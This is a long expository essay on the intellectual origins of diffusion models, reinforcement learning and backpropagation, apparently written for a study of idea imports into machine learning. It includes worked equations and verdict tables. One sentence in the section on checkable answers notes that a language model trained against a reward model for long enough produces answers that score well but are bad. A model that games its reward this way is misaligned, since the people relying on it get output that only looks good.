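The first diffusion models produced unimpressive images. On handwritten digits, the model by Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues came close to a GAN, with an estimated log-likelihood of 317 bits against the GAN's 325 (higher is better), but photographs were much harder. Sohl-Dickstein told Quanta Magazine that he would squint at the outputs and decide that a coloured blob looked like a truck. GANs made better images much faster, and he does not think people found his method exciting at the time.

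Some also believed that the method could not scale. In a later revision of their 2019 paper, Song and Ermon object that training requires simulating chains of thousands of steps. This seems mistaken, at least for Gaussian noise, because the 2015 training objective splits into a separate term for each step, and the closed-form formula for x_t lets a program train on any one term directly.

Score-based modelling also had a discouraging record. In the published reviews of Song and Ermon's accepted paper (NeurIPS, 2019), one reviewer knew of no earlier success at modelling the score directly and mentioned that a team including Hyvärinen had tried something similar and reported failure.

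Some useful parts did not exist yet. Ho and colleagues used a U-Net, a network design published in 2015 for medical images, and added self-attention, group normalisation (2018) and the Transformer's way of encoding position (2017). Their tests varied the loss but not the network, so it is unclear how much these parts contributed.

Computing power was probably not the main obstacle. Training the CIFAR-10 model took 10.6 hours on hardware roughly equal to eight of Nvidia's V100 chips, or about 85 chip-hours. A well-equipped university group could have trained it in 2017, when the V100 appeared.

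The first diffusion model came 18 years after Jarzynski's paper, and it took another five years to make one work well, for a total lag of 23 years. The last five years matter most for automated research, because by then the outside idea was already in a machine learning conference paper. The remaining work was choosing a network, a noise schedule and a loss, and automated systems do that kind of trial and error well. But they would have had to keep working on a method that was performing worse than GANs.

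### Which parts came from outside

| Part of the method | Where the inventors got it |
|---|---|
| Turning data into noise in small steps and learning the reverse | Nonequilibrium physics, with a close relative in statistics |
| Gaussian form of the reverse steps | Probability theory |
| Reversal in continuous time | Control theory |
| Score matching | Statistics and machine learning |
| Langevin sampling | Physics originally, but already in use in machine learning |
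| U-Net, self-attention and normalisation | Machine learning |
| Noise prediction with equal weights | Worked out for diffusion models in 2020 |
| Larger models and control by text prompts | Machine learning |

Diffusion models needed both the outside ideas and the components developed within machine learning. The outside ideas supplied the basic procedure, but with the 2015 network and loss it produced coloured blobs. The machine learning components made it a practical image generator, and most of them had also been available to GAN researchers.

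### Whether machine learning needed the thermodynamics

Since 2022, researchers have had a way to build very similar models without mentioning thermodynamics. It is called flow matching, and *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) traces it to three papers from that year. In its simplest form, a program takes a real image x and a random noise image n and draws a straight line between them. At time t the point on the line is

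y_t = t·x + (1−t)·n

and it moves with velocity x−n. The training program minimises

average of ‖v_θ(y_t, t) − (x−n)‖²

where v_θ is the network's guess at the velocity. To make a new image, it starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity. A student could learn all this without hearing of Jarzynski or a random process. If so, perhaps the physics was only a helpful story, and diffusion should count as inspiration only.

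But flow matching keeps most of the diffusion mechanism. It also mixes images with noise in changing proportions and trains a network to undo the mixing. The targets are interchangeable too, because rearranging the formula for y_t gives x−n = (y_t−n)/t, so a network that predicts the noise can also supply the velocity. *Generative Predictive Control* (2025) describes the two methods as equivalent under some technical conditions, and *Symmetrical Flow Matching* (2025) treats diffusion models as a special case of flow matching.

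Flow matching offers a simpler derivation, but it appeared two years after diffusion models had begun to work well, so its inventors very probably knew about them. It therefore does not show that anyone would have found the method without the original derivation.

There is better evidence that the field could have advanced without the 2015 paper. *Symmetrical Flow Matching* also presents flow matching as a generalisation of continuous normalizing flows, a machine learning method from 2018 that needed computationally intensive simulation during training. Researchers might have removed the need for this simulation without thinking about diffusion. Song and Ermon had most of the necessary ideas in 2019 without knowing Sohl-Dickstein's work. They drew on Langevin dynamics and simulated annealing, which originated in physics but had reached machine learning and optimisation long before.

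So the thermodynamics was probably not essential, and going without it might have delayed the field by only a year or two. But diffusion, like speculative decoding, is still an idea from another field that worked, even if machine learning could have found it another way.

### Diffusion models in 2026

Both versions remain in use. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026), a survey of methods for filling in missing parts of medical images, still introduces the subject with the equations from 2020. *A Theory on Flow Matching with Neural Networks* (2026) calls flow matching a state-of-the-art approach. The methods have also spread beyond pictures. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) lists video, protein and materials design, and weather forecasting, and flow matching is also used for speech and robotics.

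Diffusion is harder to apply to text because a word cannot be made slightly noisy the way a pixel can. One solution is to replace symbols at random. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues tried this in 2015 with strings of 20 binary digits in which every fifth digit was a one. Their model learned to reverse random flips and reproduced the pattern almost perfectly. Another solution is to blank out symbols. Ho and colleagues observed that if each step blanks out one more item in a fixed order, learning to reverse the steps amounts to training a model to predict one item after another, as an ordinary language model does. Even so, at the end of 2024 *Flow Matching Guide and Code* listed images, video and audio as established uses of flow matching but described language modelling only as an "exciting possibility".

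Physicists now study diffusion models. *Emergence of Nonequilibrium Latent Cycles in Unsupervised Generative Modeling* (2025) cites a 2024 article in *Nature Communications* on the dynamical regimes of diffusion models and a 2025 article in *Physical Review X* that uses nonequilibrium thermodynamics to relate the models' speed to their accuracy. This work came after the method succeeded, so it does not affect the verdict.

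### The verdict

Diffusion models count as an import under the strict, middle and broad rules. This is because Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues knew and cited the physics, and the finished method still breaks data down in small random steps and learns to reverse them.

The verdict under the strict rule is the least certain. The Jarzynski equality and Neal's annealed importance sampling are the same technique in two fields, and the 2015 paper cites both. A coder who credited Neal would classify diffusion as an import from statistics, which the strict rule excludes. The paper's title and its authors' account of how they developed the method support crediting physics.

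## Tracing reinforcement learning back to psychology and control theory

Reinforcement learning, unlike diffusion models, has no single founding paper. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists studied how animals learn from reward and control theorists worked out how to make the best series of decisions, with little contact between them. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton did much to bring the two together, and in March 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave them the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. ACM president Yannis Ioannidis said in the announcement that cognitive science, psychology and neuroscience inspired the field. The original papers show which of these supplied parts of the algorithms themselves.

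### Trial and error

The psychologist Edward Thorndike watched cats learn to escape from puzzle boxes. In 1911 he stated the law of effect: an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if the response brought satisfaction, and less likely if it brought discomfort.

Early computer scientists quickly took up the idea of learning by trial and error. In 1948 Alan Turing described a "pleasure-pain system" that made random choices, kept them after pleasure and cancelled them after pain. In the early 1960s Donald Michie built a noughts-and-crosses player out of matchboxes, one for each position, filled with coloured beads that stood for moves. He chose each move by drawing a bead at random from the matching box. After the game he added beads to the boxes he had used or removed some, depending on the result.

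Interest then faded as most researchers turned to supervised learning, in which a program is trained on examples labeled with the right answers. According to *A Rewarding Line of Work* in Communications of the ACM, Sutton noticed the gap as an undergraduate at Stanford in the mid-1970s. Most of the work he found in the library was on pattern recognition, but he knew from psychology that animals "do things to get rewards". Harry Klopf had made a similar complaint in 1972, and his ideas strongly influenced both Sutton and Barto.

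The law of effect has trouble explaining how animals learn from delayed rewards. Watkins's lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a rat running towards a cup that holds a reward. Halfway there, the rat has received nothing, so why doesn't it learn that going halfway is pointless and stop setting out?

### Optimal control

Control theorists had a good answer to the rat's problem, although they developed it for other purposes. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman studied what researchers now call Markov decision processes. At each step a system is in some state, a controller chooses an action, and the system delivers a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of each reward and new state depend only on the current state and the action.

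Bellman gave each state a value, which is the total reward the controller can expect from there on if it always chooses well. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 one step away is worth 0.9 now. The halfway point has value because it leads to the cup, even though it brings no reward itself.

Dynamic programming is Bellman's family of methods for calculating these values. In 1960 Ronald Howard added policy iteration. It starts with any policy (a rule for choosing actions), calculates the value of every state under it, switches to the actions that look best given those values, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

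Both methods require the controller to know every probability and reward in advance, but an animal in a new place doesn't know them. The calculation also tends to work backwards from the goal, while learning has to proceed forwards in time. For decades hardly anyone connected dynamic programming with learning, partly because of these differences but probably mainly because researchers worked in different disciplines with different goals.

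### Learning from a change of prediction

Temporal-difference (TD) learning made the connection possible. A program that learns this way corrects each prediction using the next one, without waiting for the final outcome.

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, identifies Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program as the earliest known use of temporal-difference learning. The program compared its evaluations of successive positions and adjusted the earlier one towards the later one. Samuel never tied the evaluations to actual wins and losses, so a program that gave every position the same score would have satisfied his rule. He saw the program get worse during long sessions of self-play and found that resetting its largest weight to zero helped. His idea apparently came from Claude Shannon's 1950 proposal for a chess program, and he did not refer to animal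 learning.

Sutton and Barto came to the method through psychology. In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin discovered blocking. If an animal has learned that a light predicts food, and the experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the animal learns almost nothing about the sound, because the light already predicts the food and its arrival is no surprise. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner expressed this idea as an equation in which learning is proportional to the error in the animal's prediction.

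The equation treats a whole trial as a single event, so it cannot explain another old result. Pavlov's assistant trained a dog to salivate at the sound of a metronome that came before food. He then showed the dog a black square followed by the metronome, with no food. After ten such trials the dog salivated at the square. The metronome had itself become a reward, which psychologists call a secondary reinforcer.

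Sutton developed Klopf's ideas into learning rules that could handle such cases. In 1981, he and Barto published an early version in *Psychological Review* as a model that also applied to animal conditioning.

### The equations side by side

| Rule | Form |
|---|---|
| Bellman equation | V(s) = max over actions *a* of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ given s, a) · V(s′) ] |
| Rescorla–Wagner rule | V_X ← V_X + α · (R − V_total) |
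| Temporal-difference update | V(s) ← V(s) + α · [ r + γ · V(s′) − V(s) ] |

In the Bellman equation and the TD update, V(s) is the value of state s, r is the reward and s′ is the next state. The sum Σ runs over all possible next states, each weighted by its probability p. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, V_X is the strength of cue X, V_total is the combined strength of all the cues present, and R is the strength the outcome can support. The step size α sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

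The TD update has the same structure as the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a step size multiplied by the difference between a target and the current prediction. Its target, r + γV(s′), matches the expression inside Bellman's brackets, except that it uses only the action the learner took and the state that followed, rather than a maximum over actions and an average over next states. The learner therefore doesn't need to know any probabilities. If γ is zero, the target is the reward, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

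Suppose the black square has value 0 and the metronome has value 1. The square brings no food, so the reward is 0. With a discount of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, the update gives

V(square) ← 0 + 0.1 × [0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0] = 0.09

A second trial raises the value to 0.171, and if the metronome keeps its value, the square's value approaches 0.9. The Rescorla–Wagner rule would leave it at 0, because no food arrives. (In real experiments the metronome slowly loses its value too, and the effect fades.)

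Sutton reached V(s′) through the idea of a secondary reinforcer, so the match with Bellman's equation doesn't mean he copied it. In his 1988 paper, he says only that the steps for constructing a TD method are "very similar" to those for setting up a dynamic programming problem, and he credits the discounted form of the error to a 1977 paper by Ian Witten.

Sutton and Barto pointed out in 1981 that psychology's Rescorla–Wagner rule is almost identical to a rule that the engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960. Sutton's 1988 derivation starts from the Widrow–Hoff rule. Psychology's distinctive contribution was therefore the use of a prediction as a reward, more than error correction. Samuel had independently found something close to this, but Sutton and Barto recognised the link to his program only after their early work.

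Sutton also explains why learning from a prediction can work better than learning from the actual result. Suppose a player reaches a new position in a board game, moves from there into one that loses 90% of the time, and happens to win. A method that learns only from results will rate the new position as winning, while a TD method will rate it as bad, which is probably correct.

### How Q-learning joined the lines

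In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson used TD learning to balance a pole on a moving cart. One part of their program, the critic, learned to predict failure. The other part, the actor, chose which way to push the cart and learned from changes in the critic's predictions. The program worked, but nobody had a general theory to explain why.

In *Turing Award 2025*, Chris Watkins describes how he came to connect reinforcement learning with dynamic programming. In 1987 he was working at the Philips research laboratory in England, having left Cambridge without finishing a doctorate on how children learn. At a machine learning workshop in California, he grew bored and interrupted a speaker to ask about animal learning. Sutton liked the question and gave him some papers during the coffee break, including the one on pole-balancing. Watkins read it repeatedly on the flight home. He then searched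 the small, slightly outdated company library for a theory that would explain it, and found a 1962 book on dynamic programming by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus.

The book assumed that the whole decision process was known. Watkins wondered what an animal living inside such a process could learn from experience alone. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), he begins with behavioural ecologists, who could use dynamic programming to calculate an animal's best behaviour. He considers it implausible that animals do such calculations themselves, and shows how to reorganise them into small steps an animal could take. The simplest method is Q-learning:

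Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max over *a′* of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. The maximum comes from Bellman's equation, the step size and the error come from TD learning, and the experience comes from trial and error. The learner picks the action with the highest Q, except for occasional random choices that keep it exploring, and it needs no model of how the environment works.

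Peter Dayan, then a graduate student in Edinburgh, pointed out a gap in Watkins's proof that the method finds the right values, and the two published a corrected version in 1992. The same year, Gerald Tesauro's program used TD learning to learn backgammon, a game with about 10^20 positions. Later versions rivalled the best human players.

The idea also returned to control theory when Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) presented Q-learning at a conference of control engineers as a computationally simple way to control non-linear systems. Control theory is also part of the history of backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks.

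### From machine learning to the brain

The most famous link between reinforcement learning and the brain came after the algorithms. Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues had spent years recording from monkey neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward. Montague et al. (1996) used TD learning to explain recordings of this kind. Read Montague recalled that the study was rejected seven times before it appeared, according to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society. Schultz, Dayan (who had earlier repaired Watkins's proof) and Montague then presented the theory alongside the data in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997).

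In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a light came on, and then received fruit juice. The neurons' activity followed the TD error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), in three situations. To keep the numbers simple, let the juice be worth 1 and γ be 1:

| Situation | TD error | What most of the neurons did |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected juice | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | Fired a burst |
| Light after training, then expected juice | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 at the light, 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 at the juice | Fired at the light but not at the juice |
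| Light, but no juice | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 when the juice is due | Dropped below their normal rate at that moment |

Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons behaved this way, depending on the response. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes the basic finding as one of the most replicated in neuroscience. Experimenters have also tested it causally. When they stimulated dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking experiment, the rats learned about the added cue that they would otherwise have ignored.

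Dudhabhate and Costa also describe results that the theory cannot easily explain. Dopamine neurons can respond when an animal gets a different reward of the same size, and dopamine contributes to learning even when there is no reward. The two researchers expect neuroscientists either to improve the theory considerably or to abandon it. Neither outcome would change the reason for using the algorithms, which is how well they work in machines.

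The TD model also contributed to psychology. It predicted that blocking would fail if the new cue started before the old one. Nobody had observed this when Sutton and Barto introduced the model, but James Kehoe and colleagues confirmed it in experiments on rabbits in 1987.

Because ideas moved in both directions, their origins are easy to misread. Neuroscientists applied TD learning, an existing algorithm, to their recordings of dopamine activity, but someone who knew only that the two are similar might conclude that computer scientists had copied the brain. This history fits Gershman's view that ideas have mostly moved from AI to neuroscience. Ioannidis is still partly right about neuroscience, because Klopf's 1972 theory of neurons supplied the eligibility trace, a fading record of recent states or actions that lets a program give them some of the credit when a reward arrives later.

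### Preference training in language models

Backgammon has a clear winner, but a helpful answer to a question does not come with a score. Developers of language models got around this by asking people which of two answers they prefer, and a formula from 1952 turns such choices into scores. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry designed it for experiments in which judges compare items in pairs, such as taste tests. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

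probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two answers have equal scores, each is assigned a 50% chance of being the one a person chooses. An answer that leads by one point is assigned a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points an 88% chance. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to assign scores that make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

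Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used this approach in 2017 to train simulated robots and agents that play video games. Their paper cites Bradley and Terry. OpenAI later applied the approach to language models. Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage, but its standard form still uses Bradley and Terry's formula.

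Statistics is a better answer than psychology for the source of the formula, because Christiano and colleagues say they follow the Bradley–Terry model. A coder would still have some grounds for crediting psychology, because Christiano and colleagues also cite a rule of choice by the psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard, and the formula is a special case of that rule.

### Policy gradients

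A language model could produce an astronomical number of different answers, so a program cannot keep a table of their values. Developers mostly use policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of the model's outputs. If the model gives answer y the probability p(y) and the answer earns reward R(y), the average reward is the sum of p(y)R(y) over all answers. Its gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters, is

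Σ R(y) · ∇p(y) = Σ p(y) · R(y) · ∇log p(y)

because ∇log p(y) equals ∇p(y)/p(y). The right-hand side is an average over the model's own answers, so a program can estimate it by sampling some answers, scoring them and making the good ones more probable. It does not have to know why an answer was good.

Ronald Williams, who co-wrote the 1991 paper for control engineers, published this policy gradient method for neural networks in 1992. By the late 1980s, simulation researchers such as Peter Glynn were using the same mathematical identity to work out, for example, how the average wait in a queue would change if the server worked slightly faster. There is no clear evidence that Williams took it from them. He presented his method as a development of earlier work on neural networks and on learning automata, which are simple machines that adjust the probabilities of their actions. An idea needs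 positive evidence to count as an import, so policy gradients are classed as an internal advance with a close parallel in simulation research.

### Checkable answers, 2024–2026

A reward model only imitates human judgment, so a language model trained against it for long enough will produce answers that score well but are bad. In mathematics and programming, a computer can instead compare a final answer with the known solution or run the code against tests. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, showed how much reinforcement learning could improve a model's step-by-step reasoning. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method. It trained one model on checkable problems without first training it on worked examples of reasoning, and the model's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

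DeepSeek's learning rule is a policy gradient with a simple baseline. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and the program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. DeepSeek also divides these values by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the above-average answers more probable.

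Williams's 1992 method already allowed a baseline, and the answer checkers came from programming and mathematics, which AI companies knew well. The advance was applying a known method to strong pretrained models, with rewards that are harder to exploit. None of the main steps up to 2026 seems to have needed a new idea from another field.

The Decoder's *Algorithms from the 1980s power today's AI breakthroughs* links Barto and Sutton's work to today's reasoning models. That is true of the general framework but less so of the particular algorithms. Earlier preference training usually included a critic that learned with TD errors, but DeepSeek's method has no critic. It simply makes rewarded responses more likely, much as Thorndike's law of effect describes.

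### How long the ideas waited

Dynamic programming took 32 years to get from Bellman's 1957 book to Watkins's thesis. The Rescorla–Wagner rule took about nine years to reach the 1981 paper. Bradley and Terry's formula took 65 years to reach the work on robots and video games, although engineers were already using it in 2005 to train neural networks to rank search results.

The delay for dynamic programming is better explained by researchers not having read each other's work. Witten published a TD rule for Markov decision processes in 1977, but Sutton and Barto came across it only in 1981, as they were finishing their own actor and critic. Slow computers explain little of the delay, because Q-learning can solve small problems with very little arithmetic. A system that had read everything available in 1978 would have had nearly all the parts of Q-learning eleven years before Q-learning appeared.

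An automated research system would also have needed a reason to combine ideas from psychology and control theory. Watkins turned to dynamic programming because he was puzzled by a program that already worked and was interested in animals. His question would have been irrelevant to a narrow pipeline set up to keep the pole balanced for longer. Researchers have since used programs to search for reinforcement learning rules, but people chose what those programs could try. Personal history mattered too. Sutton's first degree was in psychology, and Dayan himself brought TD learning to neuroscience.

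### Verdicts on the parts

| Part | Verdict | Strict | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from reward by trial and error | Working import from psychology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Temporal-difference learning | Working import from psychology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dynamic programming in Q-learning | Working import from optimisation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bradley–Terry model in preference training | Working import from statistics | No | Yes | Yes |
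| Policy gradients | Internal advance | No | No | No |
| Training on checkable answers | Internal advance | No | No | No |

Counted as a single advance, reinforcement learning is an import under all three rules. Sutton and Barto published the early version of TD learning in a psychology journal before the method was well known in machine learning, so the evidence that it was imported does not depend on anyone's memory.

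Dynamic programming is the most borderline case. It counts as optimisation because it is a general method for finding the best decisions. But a coder who treated control engineering as a separate field, like signal processing, would change its strict verdict to yes.

The coding traces each advance back only one step, so later reinforcement learning methods are classified separately from the field as a whole. DeepSeek took reinforcement learning from other machine learning researchers, so its method counts as an internal advance even though the idea of learning from reward came from psychology.

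## Tracing neural networks and backpropagation back to neuroscience, physics and control theory

Diffusion models, language models and most modern reinforcement learning programs use neural networks, and nearly all of those networks learn by backpropagation. The basic unit of these networks and a layout for processing images came from neuroscience, as the name "neural network" suggests, but a model of memory came from physics. Researchers in several fields discovered backpropagation independently, starting with control theorists.

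### The artificial neuron

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of a nerve cell. A real cell either fires or stays silent, which they treated like a statement being true or false. Their model cell fires if the number of active excitatory inputs reaches a threshold and no inhibitory input is active. With two excitatory inputs, it computes "A and B" if the threshold is two and "A or B" if the threshold is one. McCulloch and Pitts could wire such cells into a network for any logical expression that met certain conditions, but the network could not learn.

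The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt added learning in the late 1950s. His perceptron gives each input an adjustable weight, adds up the weighted inputs, and outputs 1 if the sum passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. After each mistake, it shifts the weights towards the right answer. Rosenblatt proved that the perceptron eventually stops making mistakes if some setting of the weights gets every example right.

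Rosenblatt also copied biology where it didn't help. Random, fixed wiring connected his machine's 400 light sensors to the next layer. Liu's *backstory of backpropagation* quotes the engineer Bernard Widrow, who told Rosenblatt that the machine would do better without the random layer. According to Widrow, Rosenblatt insisted on it because the human retina is built that way.

Today's neural networks keep the weighted sum and the non-linear function that follows it. They leave out most other features of the neuron, including its pulses and their timing, and their units output a range of numbers instead of a yes or no. In *Science*, Shimon Ullman called this approach to modelling the brain's circuits "highly reductionist".

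### Convolutional networks

Starting in 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells, which they called simple, responded to a line or edge at a particular angle and in a particular place. Others, which they called complex, also responded to a particular angle, but anywhere within a small area.

Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into the neocognitron, a network he published in 1980. One layer looks for small patterns at every position in an image, and the next responds if a pattern appears anywhere nearby. Further pairs of layers combine small patterns into larger ones. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network with backpropagation to read handwritten digits.

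These networks are called convolutional because they apply the same pattern detector across the whole image. If the detector looks at a square of 5 by 5 pixels in each of 576 positions, sharing it takes 25 weights, while a separate detector for each position would take 14,400 in total. Having fewer weights makes the network much easier to train.

Fukushima took the alternation of detecting and pooling from neuroscience, but not the weight sharing, which saved the most weights. The neocognitron uses shifted copies of the same detector, which departs from the evidence. As Gershman points out, Hubel and Wiesel found in 1959 that simple cells differed in size and shape, with some responding to an area more than twice as wide as others.

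Convolutional networks dominated image recognition for most of the 2010s, and the 2020 diffusion model also uses one, a U-Net. Transformers have since replaced convolutional networks in many large systems, but not in medical imaging or on small devices, where they remain common. LeCun's digit reader came 27 years after the 1962 description of complex cells, and for most of that time nobody had a good way to train the layers.

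### Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines

John Hopfield was already an established physicist when he published his memory network in 1982. He borrowed from the physics of magnetic materials, in which each atom behaves like a tiny magnet that points up or down. In a spin glass, some pairs of atoms have lower energy when they point the same way and others when they point in opposite ways. With s = +1 for up and −1 for down, the energy is

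E = −(sum over pairs of w_ij · s_i · s_j)

where w_ij is the strength of the connection between units i and j. To store a pattern, Hopfield's network sets each w_ij to the product of the two units' values in that pattern. For the pattern (+1, +1, −1), this gives w₁₂ = 1, w₁₃ = −1 and w₂₃ = −1, and the pattern has an energy of −3. If noise flips the third unit to +1, the energy rises to 1. The network then updates that unit using the other two. Their combined input is (−1)(1) + (−1)(1) = −2, which is negative, so the unit returns to −1 and the memory is restored.

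Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski turned this into a network that learns probabilities. Hinton had come across Hopfield networks and simulated annealing in the same year, and told an interviewer that he worked out the learning rule because he was due to give a talk on combining them in early 1983. Their Boltzmann machine, published in full with David Ackley in 1985, uses a formula from nineteenth-century statistical physics:

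p(s) = e^(−E(s)/T) / Z

T is a temperature and Z is the normalising constant. At T = 1, the stored pattern in the example above is e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as the damaged one. The learning rule is

change in w_ij = ε · [ (average of s_i·s_j with data) − (average of s_i·s_j running freely) ]

where ε is a small step size. Each connection needs to know only about the two units it joins, which made Hinton think the brain must work this way. But both averages come from random samples, and the difference between them is often smaller than the noise. Training also made some networks worse. Hinton eventually found that large weights prevented the network from reaching equilibrium, which the rule assumes. Liu quotes Sejnowski's finding that backpropagation was about ten times as fast.

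In 2006, Hinton and colleagues used a simplified Boltzmann machine to pretrain deep networks one layer at a time. This helped revive interest in deep networks, but within about six years better starting weights, simpler units and faster chips had made the pretraining unnecessary. Today's leading language models use neither a Hopfield memory nor a Boltzmann machine, although attention resembles the later Hopfield network described earlier.

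### Backpropagation on two weights

Backpropagation works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. The smallest useful example has one input x, one hidden unit h and one output y:

h = S(w₁ · x)

y = w₂ · h

S is the sigmoid, S(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The loss is ½(y − target)². Let x = 2, w₁ = 0, w₂ = 4 and the target be 1. The forward pass gives h = 0.5 and y = 2, so the loss is 0.5. The backward pass starts from the loss:

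1. The gradient for y is y − target = 1.
2. Because y = w₂ · h, the gradient for w₂ is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the gradient for h is 1 × 4 = 4.
3. The slope of the sigmoid is h(1 − h) = 0.25, so the gradient for the hidden unit's input is 4 × 0.25 = 1.
4. That input is w₁ · x, so the gradient for w₁ is 1 × 2 = 2.

Subtracting a tenth of each gradient changes w₁ to −0.2 and w₂ to 3.95. The output falls to about 1.59 and the loss to about 0.17.

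Backpropagation is the chain rule of calculus, applied from the output backwards so that each step reuses the result of the one before. Changing one weight at a time and measuring the effect would take a million extra runs for a network with a million weights. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, quotes the mathematician Philip Wolfe's observation that computing a function and its gradient together usually takes only about 1.5 times as much work as computing the function alone. The ratio does not grow with the number of weights, although the program has to store its intermediate results or compute them again.

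Step 3 also shows why perceptrons could not learn this way. The slope of a unit that jumps from 0 to 1 is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. The backward pass would multiply by zero, so w₁ would never change.

### The same calculation in control theory

Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson published gradient methods for control problems in 1960 and 1961. Kelley was looking for the best flight paths, which depend on a long series of steering decisions.

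A simple example is a vehicle that loses half its speed to drag every second and gets a push, u, each second:

v₁ = 0.5 · v₀ + u₀

v₂ = 0.5 · v₁ + u₁

Suppose a car starts at speed 2. Each second, drag halves its speed and the driver's push adds 1, so its speeds after one and two seconds, v₁ and v₂, are both 2. If the driver wants a final speed of 1, the loss is ½(v₂ − 1)² = 0.5. Working backwards, we get a gradient of 1 for v₂ and for the second push. Drag halves the effect of v₁ on v₂, so the gradient is 0.5 for v₁ and for the first push. Control theorists call the gradients for v₁ and v₂ costates.

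| Neural network | Control problem |
|---|---|
| Layer | Moment in time |
| Output of a layer | State of the vehicle |
| Weights | Pushes |
| Gradient for a layer's output | Costate |

Recht (2016), in *Mates of Costate*, derives backpropagation and its counterpart in control theory in the same way. He treats each layer of the network, or each moment in the control problem, as a constraint in an optimisation problem, and shows that solving for the constraints' Lagrange multipliers gives the backward pass. The control theorist Stuart Dreyfus derived the gradient formulas from the chain rule in 1962. In *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure* (Dreyfus, 1990), he concluded that neural network researchers had rediscovered them.

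### Who found it, and how

| Who | When | What they were working on |
|---|---|---|
| Kelley and Bryson | 1960–61 | Control, including flight paths |
| Ostrovskii and colleagues | 1960s, published 1971 | Models of chemical processes |
| Seppo Linnainmaa | 1970 | Rounding errors in long calculations |
| Paul Werbos | About 1971 | A mathematical model of the mind |
| David Rumelhart | 1982 | Training networks with hidden units |
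| David Parker and Yann LeCun | By 1985 | Training neural networks |
| Andreas Griewank | 1987 | Computing gradients cheaply |

Linnainmaa's version is closest to the general method used in today's software. He wanted to know how much a rounding error at each step of a calculation would affect the final result, which is the same question as how much each weight affects the loss. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) credits Linnainmaa with the first explicit, efficient method for arbitrary networks of calculations. But Linnainmaa published it in a Finnish master's thesis that did not mention neural networks, and nothing about it appeared in English until 1976.

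Werbos based backpropagation on an idea from Freud, that if A leads to B and B has an emotional charge, some of that charge flows back to A. Werbos turned this flow into derivatives. He had also studied control as a minor subject, and one of the Harvard professors assessing his work was Larry Ho, who wrote a standard control textbook with Bryson. By Werbos's account, Ho doubted that the method would work. If so, even an expert in control theory, which already had the method, did not recognise it in a different setting. Werbos eventually used the method in his 1974 thesis, which included forecasts of nationalism.

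Rumelhart arrived at backpropagation in a more ordinary way, starting from the Widrow–Hoff rule, which he knew could train a single layer of linear units. He first pretended that a deeper network was linear too, worked out how to train it, and then replaced the linear units with smooth non-linear ones. He later said he had not known about Werbos's work.

In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) trained a network on 100 of 104 facts about two family trees, such as who Colin's aunts were, and it then got the other four right. Its hidden units came to represent nationality, generation and branch of the family, although nobody had labelled these for it. The paper cites no control theory among its four references and says that the procedure is not a plausible model of learning in brains.

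### Would it have come anyway?

Backpropagation would almost certainly have been found without control theory. Werbos, Parker, LeCun and Rumelhart all reached it through work on learning, the last three within about four years of each other. There is no sign that Rumelhart needed Bryson's control theory papers.

Reading the control theory papers could still have saved neural network researchers a lot of time. Around 1960, Rosenblatt and Widrow were both trying to train networks with more than one adjustable layer, and Widrow later said they would have given their "eye teeth" for something like backpropagation. Control theorists published the calculation behind it at about that time, about twenty years before Rumelhart found it.

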